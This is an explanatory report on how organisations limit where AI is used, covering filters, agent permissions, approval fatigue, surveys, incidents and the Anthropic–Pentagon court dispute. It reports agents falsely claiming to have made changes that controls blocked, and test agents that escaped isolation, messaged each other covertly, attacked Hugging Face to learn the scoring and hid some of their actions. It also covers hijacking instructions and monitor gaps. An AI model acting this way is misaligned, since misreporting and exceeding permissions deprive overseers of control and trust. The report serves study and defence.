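Newer models probably do better, but models vary enough that an organisation should test the one it intends to use. One mistake can also lead to more. After Llama 3.3, acting as a human resources assistant, answered one disguised question, its refusal rate for plainly unrelated questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. Adding a reminder of the system prompt after each request helped some models a lot, but it made Google's Gemma 3 refuse most of the questions it was supposed to answer.

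The test was also easier than the hospital's problem. An exam question about mathematics has little to do with banking, whereas triage involves the same patients, notes and vocabulary as writing a letter. Errors are probably more common when the tasks are this similar.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how the company's own security testers attacked several agents. The most common safeguard they encountered was a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, and they routinely got around it. NVIDIA concludes that organisations should enforce their controls outside the model.

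### Training and filters

A developer can also change the model itself. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024), a study from IBM, compared several ways of doing this on small models that are now old. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples in which permitted requests get good answers and other requests get "I cannot answer that". Another method, called circuit breakers, changes the model's internal representations of unwanted requests so much that it can't answer them normally, while keeping its representations of permitted requests the same.

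In tests on classification and writing tasks, the model refused 42% of unwanted requests of kinds absent from the training examples when it had only a system prompt. Circuit breakers raised this to 79%, while wrongful refusals stayed at 10%. Circuit breakers worked better when the examples of unwanted requests were not varied, unlike fine-tuning, which worked best with varied examples.

The need for variety will remain a problem because the unwanted examples are a kind of denylist. A hospital that trained its assistant to refuse recipes and legal advice could not assume it would also refuse triage. *Steering to Say No* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs and reports few wrongful refusals. Lei and colleagues, however, got only modest gains from a similar technique.

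A filter is a separate model that reads each request or answer and blocks those outside the domain. *Fence* (2026) tested several filters on 200 questions, of which 46 were off-topic. The filter built with the paper's own method classified 76% of the 200 correctly, but a filter that blocked nothing would have scored 77%. The other published score for the paper's filter implies that it caught a little under half of the off-topic questions and wrongly blocked about 15% of the on-topic ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, used as a filter, classified 72% of the 200 correctly. The sample is small, but these are poor results for a control an organisation might rely on.

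Filters also do worse on problems they were not designed for. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter for harmful content. The filter flagged 85% of one collection of violations while wrongly blocking 9% of harmless cases. It flagged only 54% of instructions planted to hijack an agent, while wrongly blocking 10% of harmless cases.

An organisation can't learn these rates by counting how many requests its filter blocks, as *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out. If a filter blocks 2% of requests, all of those blocks could be mistakes. To measure the rates, somebody has to label a sample of both blocked and allowed requests by hand.

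### A mathematical limit on off-topic answers

Test results can become outdated as soon as someone finds a new way to word a request. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, propose a limit that holds for every possible request. A model has a domain certificate at level ε if, for any request x and any answer y in a set of forbidden answers, the chance of the model giving that answer is at most ε:

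P(y | x) ≤ ε

The method uses two models. The main model is capable enough to answer almost anything. The other, the guide, is a small model trained only on text from the permitted domain, so it gives any other text a very low probability.

The main model proposes an answer. The system releases it only if the main model's probability for the answer is, on average, no more than c times the guide model's for each token (a word or part of a word). Otherwise, the system tries again. After T rejected answers, it declines to respond.

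An answer of n tokens can therefore pass only if the main model's probability for it is at most cⁿ·G(y), where G(y) is the guide's probability. The chance that one attempt produces and releases the answer can't exceed this amount, and T attempts can't exceed T times as much:

P(y | x) ≤ T·cⁿ·G(y)

The request x does not appear on the right-hand side. The guide does not take the request as input, so nobody can raise the limit by rewording it.

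Suppose c is 4, the system makes one attempt, and the guide gives each token of a ten-token forbidden answer a probability of 0.01. The limit is (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about one in 100 trillion. If a cleverly worded request made the main model almost certain to give this answer, the system would reject it because the two models' probabilities for it would be too far apart. The answer could pass only if the main model was extremely unlikely to give it.

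For medical questions, Emde and colleagues limited the probability of each forbidden answer in their test set to one in 100,000, but their system wrongly rejected 15% of proper answers. Its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a limit of one in ten billion, the score fell to 47.7%.

The certificate is weaker than it first appears because it limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately. An off-topic answer can be worded in countless ways, so the total probability of giving one could be large even if each wording is very unlikely. Emde and colleagues say that calculating this total is impractical. They also had to set the limit using a finite sample of forbidden answers.

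The guide also evaluates only the answer, not the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot, for which "Once a year" is a good answer about tax reports and a terrible one about showers. In the hospital, a guide trained on letters would probably reject a recipe, but it might accept a ranking of patients written as a letter. The method is therefore most useful for keeping an assistant away from subjects far from its domain.

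### One purchase, step by step

Permissions held outside the model limit its actions without any need to interpret language. Suppose a ward manager asks a hospital's procurement agent to buy 200 boxes of gloves. The controls that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend could work as follows.

1. The agent proves its identity with its own cryptographic key, which the hospital has registered. It doesn't share a key with other agents or borrow a manager's login, so the hospital can cut off this agent alone.
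2. The agent chooses from an allowlist of tools, which lets it search the catalogue, ask for prices, draft orders and submit approved payments. It has no tool for changing a contract or a supplier's bank details.
3. The agent contacts a supplier. The hospital's network refuses every connection except those to a short list of addresses, so the agent can't send contracts to a stranger.
4. Before each action, a separate service checks whether this agent may take it, for this person, at this moment.
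5. The agent drafts the order, and a member of the finance staff approves the payment. The hospital decides in advance which actions need approval and does not leave that to the agent.
6. The tools and the checking service record each step in a log that the agent can't alter.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) shows why the fourth step has to happen every time. In its example, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on computer hardware. The negotiation takes several days, and in that time a manager corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller is another organisation, so the company can't simply reverse the deal and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

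*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) finds that approval protects only the effects the person is asked about. If the payment approval screen shows the amount but not the bank account, the finance officer could approve the correct sum for the wrong recipient.

### The confused deputy

The agencies illustrate what happens without these controls with an example. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's excessive privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off alerts, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

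Several of the controls in the glove purchase would have limited this attack. An agent without a tool for editing contracts could not have edited one, however persuasive the attacker was. A finance officer could have noticed an unexpected payment.

Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy": someone without authority gets a trusted program to use its authority for them. The agencies also give an example with no outside attacker. An organisation lets an agent write to files across its computers so that it can install security updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, and nobody checks whether the employee does.

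NVIDIA recommends matching the agent's permissions to those of the person using it. The agent could then delete the logs only for someone already allowed to delete them. This would not help if an attacker hid instructions in a document that an authorised manager asked the agent to read, because the agent would be acting with the manager's authority. The hospital would still need the tool list, the network rules and the payment approval.

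### What permissions miss, and what they cost

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that an agent can respect all its permissions and still exceed its task. The invented hospital has the same problem, since drafting a letter and ranking patients both require permission to read notes and write text. The single-letter form suggested earlier would help by letting software check part of the task boundary.

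Permissions also don't guarantee that an agent will describe its actions truthfully. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) counted 290 test runs in which an agent made a false claim. Typically, an outside control blocked a change and the agent then told a customer or colleague that it had made the change. All 19 models made a false claim at least once. If a hospital's systems blocked an agent's order for gloves, the agent could still tell the ward manager that the gloves were coming. The confirmation should come from the ordering system instead of the agent.

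Strict permissions also make agents less useful. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with few restrictions and then under a strict policy that removed administrator rights, limited network connections to an allowlist and made most files read-only. Every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. Seven of the tasks became impossible because they required something the policy prohibited.

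Some of this may be avoidable. The agents had no warning of the restrictions and discovered them only when an action failed. Many then kept trying until they ran out of time. An organisation could describe the restrictions in the system prompt, which would be a poor way to enforce them but might prevent pointless attempts.

### When people stop reading

The glove purchase needed one human approval. Many agents ask for approval far more often, and people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

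That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts are probably for harmless actions. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

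*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports from ordinary use of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions went through on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the files.

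Asking people to set rules in advance did not work well in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them professional programmers, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information let through about 60% of the excessive actions, compared with about 40% for those asked to approve each action separately. The main reason was that 114 of the 140 standing rules were "ask", which only postponed the decision, and participants then approved most of the excessive actions when prompted.

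Anthropic's "auto mode" replaces most permission prompts with a second model that checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. In Anthropic's test, auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. The company began making it the default in August 2026, and newer releases start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

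Anthropic has an interest in these results, and other evidence is less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test using deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed a significantly larger share of dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported at the time, partly because it did not check file edits. In Yan's experiment, automated review let through about 46% of the excessive actions, which was no better than asking people each time. Yan's participants may have done so much better than Anthropic's testers because they saw at most 18 prompts, written in plain language.

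Auto mode is also a filter and has a filter's weaknesses, even though it does a job people used to do. It can reasonably replace a tired person who approves routine commands, but not the network rules or the limits on tools. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends running auto mode in an isolated environment.

An organisation can also ask for approval less often. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated tired users and found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter, such as payments. Asking about a whole plan instead of each step may also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

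*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than growing trust, so a tool should not treat it as permission for future actions. This matters particularly under opt-in access, because a click on "always allow" can widen the approved domain, and the employee who clicks it usually has no authority to do so. The organisation could remove that option for any action outside the original approval.

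### Agents that deal with other organisations

A hospital can apply these controls to its own agent, but not to a supplier's. In their framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a marketplace with agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority.

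In a shared marketplace, organisations can agree on what terms such as "place order" mean and allow a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final. Reid and colleagues advise treating every unfamiliar agent on the open internet as a possible attacker. An organisation can stay out, lock down its own agent, or let a general-purpose agent rely on shared systems for checking other agents' identities and reputations.

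A locked-down agent has few tools, narrow goals and set procedures, and it exchanges information with other agents in fixed formats. Reid and colleagues think this suits jobs such as processing claims or giving customers standard answers. The drawback is that the agent has less freedom to act and is "far less general purpose". For example, a locked-down procurement agent could reorder gloves from approved suppliers at agreed prices but could not look for a new supplier during a shortage.

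A general-purpose agent could find new suppliers for a hospital, but Reid and colleagues describe the shared systems it would depend on as largely immature. One party can register many false identities and use them to recommend itself, so a supplier's good reputation might be worthless. For now, the hospital could let a locked-down agent handle routine orders and have its purchasing staff find new suppliers.

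## What do weak boundaries cost?

If an organisation approves a domain but fails to enforce its limits, it can suffer direct harm, such as a leaked record or a decision based on a false statement. It can also have false assurance. It has gone through the review and the wait without getting the protection of approval, and its managers may take risks they would have avoided if they had known the limits were not working.

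AI use can go beyond what was approved when a system's permissions grow, when someone uses output from a minor task in a serious decision, when staff turn to unapproved tools, or when an agent exceeds its limits on its own.

### How permissions accumulate

A team running a pilot may give its agent broad access to get it working, then leave that access in place when the pilot ends. An assistant that searches a company's files can also bring up documents that somebody shared with the whole staff years ago and forgot. The permissions were always too broad, but few people would have found the documents by browsing.

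Three surveys from 2026 suggest that such problems are common. Companies that sell security or governance software sponsored all three, so they have an interest in the results.

Cequence Security sponsored the first survey, in which the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates questioned 202 technology and security leaders at large organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the organisations. This had a measurable effect at 29%, while about 36% caught a near miss before it did material harm. Together these make up the 65%, so more than half of the organisations with a problem apparently stopped it in time. The survey also found that about three in ten agent pilots had stalled or stopped. Many of these had real access to company systems and credentials that nobody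 had cancelled, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*.

Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, sponsored a survey of 327 decision-makers in Britain and the United States. About three-quarters of their organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data. Poireault (2026) reported in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* that only 43% of respondents had completed a thorough permissions review first. In 9% of organisations, an agent could inherit every permission of the person who deployed it. That could be especially risky because 58% of respondents said some departments could already see confidential content they should not (Syskit, *State of M365 governance report 2026*, 2026).

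The security company Illumio published the third survey, of 1,100 decision-makers. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Zorz (2026) reports that 70% now let AI make some decisions and take some actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About a quarter said that AI had reached data it should not have, and a similar share said it had taken or triggered an unauthorised action. In *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that the most common problem, at 35%, was bad advice rather than a failed boundary. AI had made a recommendation that would have created a security risk if someone had followed it.

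Most of Illumio's respondents thought that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter said that defining an agent's permitted actions was one of their two main controls. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that organisations plan to tighten the limits once they understand an agent better, but that they rarely do.

Other surveys give different totals. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey funded by the security company Zenity, found that agents had exceeded their permissions at 53% of organisations. AAP reports that a study supported by another supplier, Rubrik, found that 98% of organisations had experienced a disruptive incident involving an agent. The surveys asked different questions of different samples, so the gap between 53% and 98% is weak evidence of how agents'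 behaviour has changed.

These percentages are also shares of organisations, not of agents. If each agent had a 1% chance of leaving its scope in a year, independently of the others, a company with ten agents would have about a 10% chance of at least one incident, and a company with a hundred would have about a 63% chance. A survey could therefore find a figure like 65% even if each agent seldom went wrong. The surveys are a good reason to expect an incident and plan for it, but a hospital could not use them to estimate the harm from one agent.

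### The Mountain View cameras

Permissions can widen without a decision by anyone in charge, as happened in Mountain View, California. In 2024 the city hired Flock Safety to install cameras that read the number plates of passing cars. State law prohibits sharing this data with agencies outside California. City policy also made access opt-in for agencies within California, which first needed authorisation from the city's police chief or someone the chief had chosen, according to Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026).

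In January 2026, the City of Mountain View announced that the limits on access to its license plate data had failed. Its *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) describes a "nationwide" search setting that Flock had turned on without the police department's permission or knowledge. Several federal agencies used it between August and November 2024 to search data from the one camera then in operation. A separate "statewide" setting let California agencies that the police had not approved search data from 29 of the eventual 30 cameras.

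The local newspaper found that more than 250 of those agencies had searched the data (*Mountain View police turn off license plate cameras after data sharing breach*, 2026). The Police Accountability Board in Berkeley, another Californian city, put the number of unauthorised searches at about 600,000 over more than a year (2026). Many of those searches probably also covered other cities' cameras, so the figure does not show how often someone was looking for a car in Mountain View.

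The wider permissions also changed the cameras' purpose. The city had approved them for its own police and selected partners, but they became part of a search system for hundreds of other agencies. Nobody can fully measure the direct harm because Flock kept no records from the period of nationwide access and cannot tell whether those searches returned any number plates.

The city blamed Flock, which assured it that the system had improved. The police chief still turned off all the cameras on 2 February, and later that month the council voted to end the contract. The city therefore also lost the approved use of the cameras, which it had said helped officers investigate burglaries, home break-ins and a reported kidnapping.

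### From a web search to a police report

People can also use an AI system's output in ways its approval didn't cover, even when the system's permissions stay the same. West Midlands Police took a false claim from Copilot after a search about a football team's past matches. The search was a minor task, but the claim ended up in a written report on whether to exclude the team's supporters from a stadium.

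The chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, examined how this happened. His letter to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), quotes the report's statement that Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in Britain against West Ham in November 2023, a match that never took place. A member of the force told inspectors that the statement came from Copilot.

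The local safety advisory group had not heard the false claim when it first advised excluding the supporters on 16 October 2025. After public criticism, its chair asked the force for a written report to support "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" on 24 October. That report contained the Copilot error, so the error was part of the case for keeping the ban, but it does not explain the group's original advice.

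The report also contained at least seven other inaccuracies, none of which Cooke attributed to AI. For instance, it said 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed at an earlier match, but the Dutch police told inspectors they had deployed 1,200. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessments. Banning Copilot would probably not have prevented most of these mistakes.

Checking the material that went into the report would have been more useful than checking the tool. Cooke found that some of the report's contents had not gone through the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence was not involved in preparing the report. Requiring a source for every factual claim could have caught both the invented match and the wrong number of officers.

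Weeks earlier, an ethics panel had questioned whether the force should use AI at all, according to The JC's *West Midlands Police used false information created by AI*. The panel's doubts could not protect anyone while officers could still search with Copilot and put the answer in a report.

### Tools that nobody approved

Most estimates of unsanctioned use count the organisations where it happens. In the Zenity-funded survey, 54% of organisations reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents. ArmorCode's *The Purple Book Community Releases New Research* (2026) describes a survey of more than 650 security leaders in which 59% acknowledged unsanctioned AI. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports on another survey, in which 82% of enterprises had agents they did not know about.

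These results make it likely that a large organisation has some unsanctioned AI use. They do not show what share of its AI use is unsanctioned, because a company with one forgotten agent counts the same as a company where most staff use personal accounts. Security managers also can't report use they have never noticed. The Swedish doctors who described using ChatGPT through personal accounts showed more clearly what people do with unapproved tools, but their answers do not give a national rate either.

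Many organisations make unsanctioned AI use easy. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) found that 31% of organisations relied mainly on written policies and employees' compliance to enforce their AI rules, and another 11% had no enforcement.

### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and let it return later that month. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block as a natural experiment, comparing software developers in Italy with developers in countries that kept access.

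Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), attracted attention for finding that output fell by about 50% in the first two working days. That figure comes from one of several measures of activity on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of some software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a normal level of about 2.4%. The other measures showed no significant change, and the effect disappeared after two days.

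*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the same researchers' earlier paper and reached a different conclusion. It covers more than 36,000 developers. In the first two working days of the ban, less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce anything on a given day. More experienced developers showed no systematic change overall, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. One possible explanation is that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes without noticing.

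The 2024 result deserves more weight because it comes from a larger sample and broader measures of output. But it does not show that blocking AI would help beginners today. Current models are far better at programming than ChatGPT was in early 2023, so a ban would probably do more harm now. Developers in Italy could also still use GitHub Copilot and rival chatbots, so the study measured the loss of only one product among several.

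Investors seem to have expected a larger loss than the small changes in developers' daily work would suggest. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed less exposed firms by about 9% during the ban. The two results are compatible because stock prices reflect what investors expect, including the possibility of a longer ban.

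The evidence that people got around the ban is suggestive but limited. The first paper found more searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and more use of Tor, a system for anonymous browsing. The second paper called its evidence on this point "tentative". Neither measured how many people reached ChatGPT by these routes.

### Does strict approval drive use out of sight?

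Critics of opt-in access argue that people who can't get approval will use AI secretly, leaving their employer with less control than before. The Italian ban gives this some support, since people appear to have looked for ways around it within days. But they were trying to get around a national block and were not necessarily hiding anything from an employer. None of the surveys compared unsanctioned use in similar departments before and after one of them tightened its rules, which would be a better test.

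Default access does not by itself reveal how staff use AI either, because a hospital may permit every use and keep no records. Staff may be more willing to discuss what they do when it is permitted, which is an advantage, but someone has to ask them.

The argument is strongest for tasks that need only text. A doctor can copy a paragraph into a chatbot on a personal phone, and the hospital can do little to stop it. The best response is probably to approve a good tool for common tasks quickly and make it easier to use than the unapproved ones. If it takes nine months to approve an assistant for writing letters, staff are more likely to ignore the approval process.

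The argument is weaker for agents that act on an organisation's systems. A nurse can't give a personal chatbot the power to change prescriptions unless the hospital's software accepts its requests. The hospital can refuse the chatbot credentials and stop staff from sharing theirs. Strict approval therefore makes most sense where the organisation controls access to whatever could cause harm. Imperfect compliance may be enough. In the earlier calculation, approval for the medication agent remained worthwhile until about 83% of use bypassed it.

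### Agents that escaped their isolation

An agent can also exceed its limits when no employee wants it to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

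Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Unintended faults in the test made some of their tasks impossible. While looking for another way to pass, agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another through a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

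The agents had permission to use the shared service because they needed it to install software. The service was not designed to stop its users from communicating, so a permission that looked harmless for one agent undermined the isolation of all of them. A reviewer who checked each agent's permissions separately could easily miss the problem.

The incident also weakens confidence in records of what agents do. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators assessed, agents successfully disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. This supports the earlier advice to keep logs that an agent cannot alter.

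The investigators relied heavily on AI to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they acknowledge that this analysis was often unreliable. Agents in the test were also asked to find ways to break into software, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary procurement agent would attack another company. It does show that a large group of agents can find and use a gap that their developer overlooked.

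### The cost of false assurance

False assurance is harder to notice than direct harm because the organisation believes its controls are working. The surveys of permissions give some idea of how common false assurance may be.

| Sponsor | What respondents believed | What they had in place |
|---|---|---|
| Cequence Security | 94% were at least somewhat confident that agents had no more access than they needed | 33% gave agents only the access they needed |
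| Syskit | 91% were confident they could see which agents were active and what they could reach | 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access |
| Illumio | 84% claimed visibility into how AI reaches data and systems | 49% could see and audit every action an agent took |

The two columns do not always contradict each other. For example, a company could know exactly what its agents can reach without having a formal policy. But confidence was a poor guide to whether agents stayed within scope. In Cequence's survey, at most 6% of respondents lacked confidence about access, while 65% had seen an agent act out of scope, so at least 59% were confident despite having seen such an incident. Some of them may have been right about access, since an agent can misuse permissions it needs.

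A boundary that fails can leave people worse off than no boundary if it makes them less careful. Suppose a hospital's agent would make 100 prescribing errors a year. Pharmacists know it has no limits, so they check carefully and catch 90, and the other 10 reach patients. The hospital then restricts the agent to simple renewals, but because of a faulty permission, the restriction prevents only half the errors. The pharmacists believe the agent is now safe, so they check less carefully and catch only 30 of the remaining 50. The other 20 reach patients, twice as many as before, and the hospital has also paid for the approval.

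These figures are invented, and the result depends on how much the pharmacists relax. If they still caught 90% of the errors, only five would reach patients, so even a faulty restriction would help. The danger comes from treating the restriction as complete. Drivers who trusted Autopilot outside its intended conditions faced a similar danger.

False assurance can also distort later decisions. If nobody records errors outside the approved domain, a hospital manager may take the clean safety record as a reason to widen the agent's access, even though a lack of recorded errors doesn't show that none occurred.

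An organisation can reduce this risk by testing its boundaries as well as its AI systems. Mountain View's police could have regularly compared the agencies searching their cameras with those they had approved, and more than 250 unfamiliar names would have been hard to miss. An organisation also needs to review the records it keeps. In Syskit's survey, 99% of organisations had turned on audit logs for Microsoft 365, but only 27% actively reviewed them with alerts.

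A hospital could use the medication agent's own account to attempt a prohibited change on a test record, then check that the system refuses it and that somebody receives an alert. It could repeat the test after each software update and whenever the agent gets a new permission. When a pilot ends, the hospital should cancel the agent's credentials, then try them to make sure they no longer work.

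## Who should decide where AI may be used?

Suppliers, the organisations that use AI and governments each claim part of the right to decide where AI may be used. In 2026, a dispute over these claims between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, reached two federal courts.

### "All lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the two sides fell out over the terms of use. These were already looser than the terms for ordinary customers and allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but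 they ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the label implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while invoking the act implies that the department needs it.

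Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which alone hears cases under the second law.

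### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The company can't see what the department asks Claude, and can't change a model or shut it down once the department has it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden.

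The department's remaining claim, that it could not trust Anthropic, rested largely on the company's criticism of the department in the press. Judge Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had failed to hear its side first. The department could still buy its AI from another company, but Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judge also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

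The D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the department on 25 September. This case concerned a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that a supplier with good intentions can meet this definition. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote "kill switch". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's reply that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using models "trapped in amber".

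The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) also relies on past incidents in which Claude's restrictions stopped it from doing what government users asked, and on a dispute over its use in a military operation abroad. Lin's account makes both look less serious. One refusal occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in the military operation, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

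Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law was aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic had written its restrictions openly into a contract. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, notes in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "deny" to mean merely declining to grant or allow something.

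The dissent's argument is stronger. Many software licences restrict what the customer may do, and under the majority's reading, a supplier that enforces such a term could count as a security risk. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, whereas the older law has "an adversary".

Both readings of the law can be correct, because the definitions differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. The courts' accounts of the government's motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government was punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to a refused contract term.

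Neither ruling is likely to be final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the other case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

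### Why the government might insist on deciding

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues, in support of the department, that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials accountable to the public. Its reasoning is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not the head of an AI company. The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that the president and the secretary must balance the risks of using a new technology against those of restricting it.

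The department also has the practical argument that a commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know it will work. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had suggested in December 2025 that the department could call it in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. If that is accurate, the department was right to object, because a military operation can't depend on getting a company's permission while it is under way.

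But the need for reliability supports clear limits as much as it supports having no limits. An exclusion in a contract tells planners in advance where they can't use Claude, so they can use something else. A restriction that Anthropic has trained into the model is more dangerous, because planners may not discover it until Claude refuses a request. The department can reduce this danger by testing. Lin's order records that the department and its cloud providers already test each new version before approving it.

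The argument from accountability is strong in principle, but voters can judge only what they know about, and many military and intelligence uses are secret. Both arguments also make a much stronger case for choosing another supplier than for punishing Anthropic. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised these concerns.

### Why a maker might refuse

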